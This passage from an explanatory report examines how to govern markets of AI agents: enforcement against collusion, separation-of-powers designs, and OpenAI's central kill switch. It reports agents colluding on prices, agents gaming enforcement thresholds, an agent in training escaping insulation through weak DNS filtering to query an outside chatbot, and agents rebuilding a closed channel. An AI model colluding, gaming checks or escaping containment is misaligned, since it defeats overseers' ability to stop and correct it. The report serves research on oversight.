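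The researchers compared a market with no rules, one in which the agents' instructions banned collusion, and one with outside enforcement. In the third, a simple program looked for signs that the firms had divided the market. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then a temporary suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn relief from penalties.

| Result over 90 runs of each version | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
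|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Total profit, compared with no rules | – | 4% lower | 16% lower |

Firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with a written ban than without one. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, including the three that paired models from different companies.

As with the deposits in Lei and colleagues' market, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule, but the agents don't have to care about the rule itself. They kept testing it, though, and 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement included at least one warning, fine or suspension.

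The program penalised much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may have learned partly to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. Total profit fell by only 16%, and some of that probably came from the fines, so customers may have gained less than the drop in severe collusion suggests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds, and say that markets with more than two firms need testing.

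### Separation of powers among agents

Other proposals divide power as constitutions do. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that one agent can often plan a job, do it and judge the result. Existing software usually separates these roles only through instructions, such as a prompt that makes one agent the reviewer. If an attacker manipulates that agent, nothing prevents it from acting outside its role.

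In Ruan's design, the software itself enforces a separation between setting the terms of a job, doing the work and checking the result before its release. The paper illustrates this with an imagined international payment, not an experiment. It comes from the NetX Foundation, which has a financial interest in the design because the foundation's own digital token is part of it.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) make people the judges. Agents propose and vote on rules for their work, and software enforces these rules as smart contracts. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents and penalise their owners. Only people can change the basic rules.

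One reason to let agents write some rules is that people tend to follow rules better when they helped make them. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues on groups that share a resource. The groups achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they couldn't communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and punish rule-breakers. In a version with AI agents, agreements backed by punishment achieved 100% of the benefit, but communication alone failed. This fits the result of the written ban on collusion.

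In a system that gives each agent one vote, a lineage of copies that makes up 60% of the agents could win every majority vote by voting alike. Ruan and Zhang look for secret voting blocs by checking whether agents rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways, but honest copies might do that too. They recognise that a compromised model could affect every agent that runs on it, including agents that check one another, and recommend using models from several providers. Their design still has no defence if the human panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

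The planned experiment involves up to 1,000 agents, including hostile ones. It replaces the human judges with fixed rules, so it can't show how well people would judge.

Companies already separate duties, for example by having one employee request a payment and another approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this can fail with AI agents because they can approve one another's requests, which amounts to approving their own. Copies of one model come close to self-approval even if they don't collude.

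| Safeguard | Does it still work if every agent is a copy of one model? |
|---|---|
| One agent reviews another's work | Poorly, because they may share a blind spot or loyalty |
| Agents vote | Poorly, because copies tend to vote alike |
| Each agent sees only what its job requires | Yes, if the agents have no other way to communicate |
| Software limits each agent's actions | Yes, unless agents with different permissions work together |
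| A fixed program approves or rejects actions | Yes, if it receives true information |
| People approve actions or stop the agents | Yes, if they have enough time and true information |

Rules can fail when the information they rely on is false, and agents often supply that information. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that agents suggest actions while a fixed program applies the rules. If the program approves payments to verified suppliers, it will approve a payment every time an agent falsely reports that the supplier is verified. The paper therefore requires other trusted components to confirm the facts, and two people to approve any change to the rules.

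### OpenAI's central switch

Insulation, the first safeguard in the DeepMind plan, failed at OpenAI in July 2026 and again in September. The second time, an agent in training exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to question an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitoring model raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later.

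On November 9 OpenAI announced a central system for halting such work, described in *Control Room*. The system covers every research job that uses a model, including training, tests and data processing. Each job gets an identification number, which it must send with every request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with the system before answering. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, it can't get output from any model.

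*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the programs that run the models because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. Far fewer programs run the models, so they are easier to control. An order to stop doesn't need the cooperation of the agents or the researcher's code. It takes effect within 35 seconds, a delay that occurs because the software briefly stores each permission to handle the volume of requests.

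Deciding to use OpenAI's kill switch can take much longer than the 35 seconds it needs to work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the clock starts only when the order reaches Control Room. At the average pace of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, agents would exchange about 300 messages in 35 seconds and about 77,000 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how often a false alarm has stopped a job.

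A person or system must also notice the problem. OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitors from the same lineage as the agents may share their blind spots, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lenient reading of the Hugging Face transcripts shows that this worry is realistic. The switch itself is simpler and doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

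OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards as "defense in depth", the same idea as DeepMind's layers. But a large population of agents now depends on one switch, so OpenAI designed it to fail safely. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the models stop answering research jobs. OpenAI also searches continually for models running outside the system. The switch doesn't cover the models that customers use, though OpenAI can withdraw those by other means. It also couldn't stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

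Stopping everything is a sensible default for research, where a halt mainly means lost work. In a market that handles hospital supplies or electricity, a sudden halt could hurt people, and an attacker might trigger one. Such a market needs circuit breakers that slow or isolate some agents first, and a safe way to keep essential services running.

### A market that people can halt and one that nobody can

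OpenAI can build one switch to stop all the agents in its research because it owns them. Reid and colleagues call this "singular governance", in which one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and controls the infrastructure they run on. In a market with 20 owners, each can stop only its own agents. If each owner independently has a 90% chance of responding to an emergency within an hour, the chance that all 20 will is about 12% (0.9^20). A switch for the whole market would require someone with authority over all the owners. US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

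Markets can also run on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Contracts on it keep running even when everyone agrees they are harmful, unless someone has built in a way to stop them. In AgentCity, outsiders can't override the contracts that agents write, which Ruan and Zhang see as part of the agents' right to govern themselves, but the human panel can freeze operations.

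The best argument for a market that nobody can halt is that anyone with the power to halt it could abuse that power, as could an agency with the power to stop training runs. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the market's central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They leave this problem open. An unstoppable market avoids that danger, but nobody could halt it to stop harmful activity, so it is a bad choice if the harm could be irreversible.

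Dividing control of the switch can reduce both risks. Suppose five independent watchdogs each have a 60% chance of noticing a real emergency in time, and a 2% chance each month of raising a false alarm. If any one of them can halt the market, they will stop 99% of emergencies but halt it needlessly in nearly 10% of months. If three must agree, needless halts almost disappear, but they will stop only 68% of emergencies. As a compromise, any one watchdog could impose a short pause, and three could extend it. The watchdogs must be independent, so they shouldn't all rely on the same AI monitor.

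### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

The evidence supports some choices more strongly than others, and most of it comes from small experiments or single incidents.

| Design choice | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different lineage to check work | Models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistakes | They still share many mistakes, and mixing developers didn't reliably prevent collusion |
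| Limit the channels between agents | Sellers with unequal information colluded less | OpenAI's agents rebuilt a channel within a day |
| Test the whole group | AI organisations sometimes behaved worse than single agents running on the same model | Nobody can run every agent in a market with many owners |
| Enforce rules from outside | Fines and suspensions cut severe collusion from 50% to 6% of runs | Agents may game the measure, and no fine is large enough to cover a catastrophe |
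| Let people stop the agents | OpenAI's September run continued for hours without an automatic stop | Someone must notice the danger and decide in time |

These choices have drawbacks. Fewer channels hinder honest coordination as well as collusion, and keeping limits secret makes them harder for agents to game but also harder for the public to check. A company can try all five on its own agents now. A market whose agents have many owners would first need an operator that those owners trust with their records and that has the legal right to stop agents it doesn't own.
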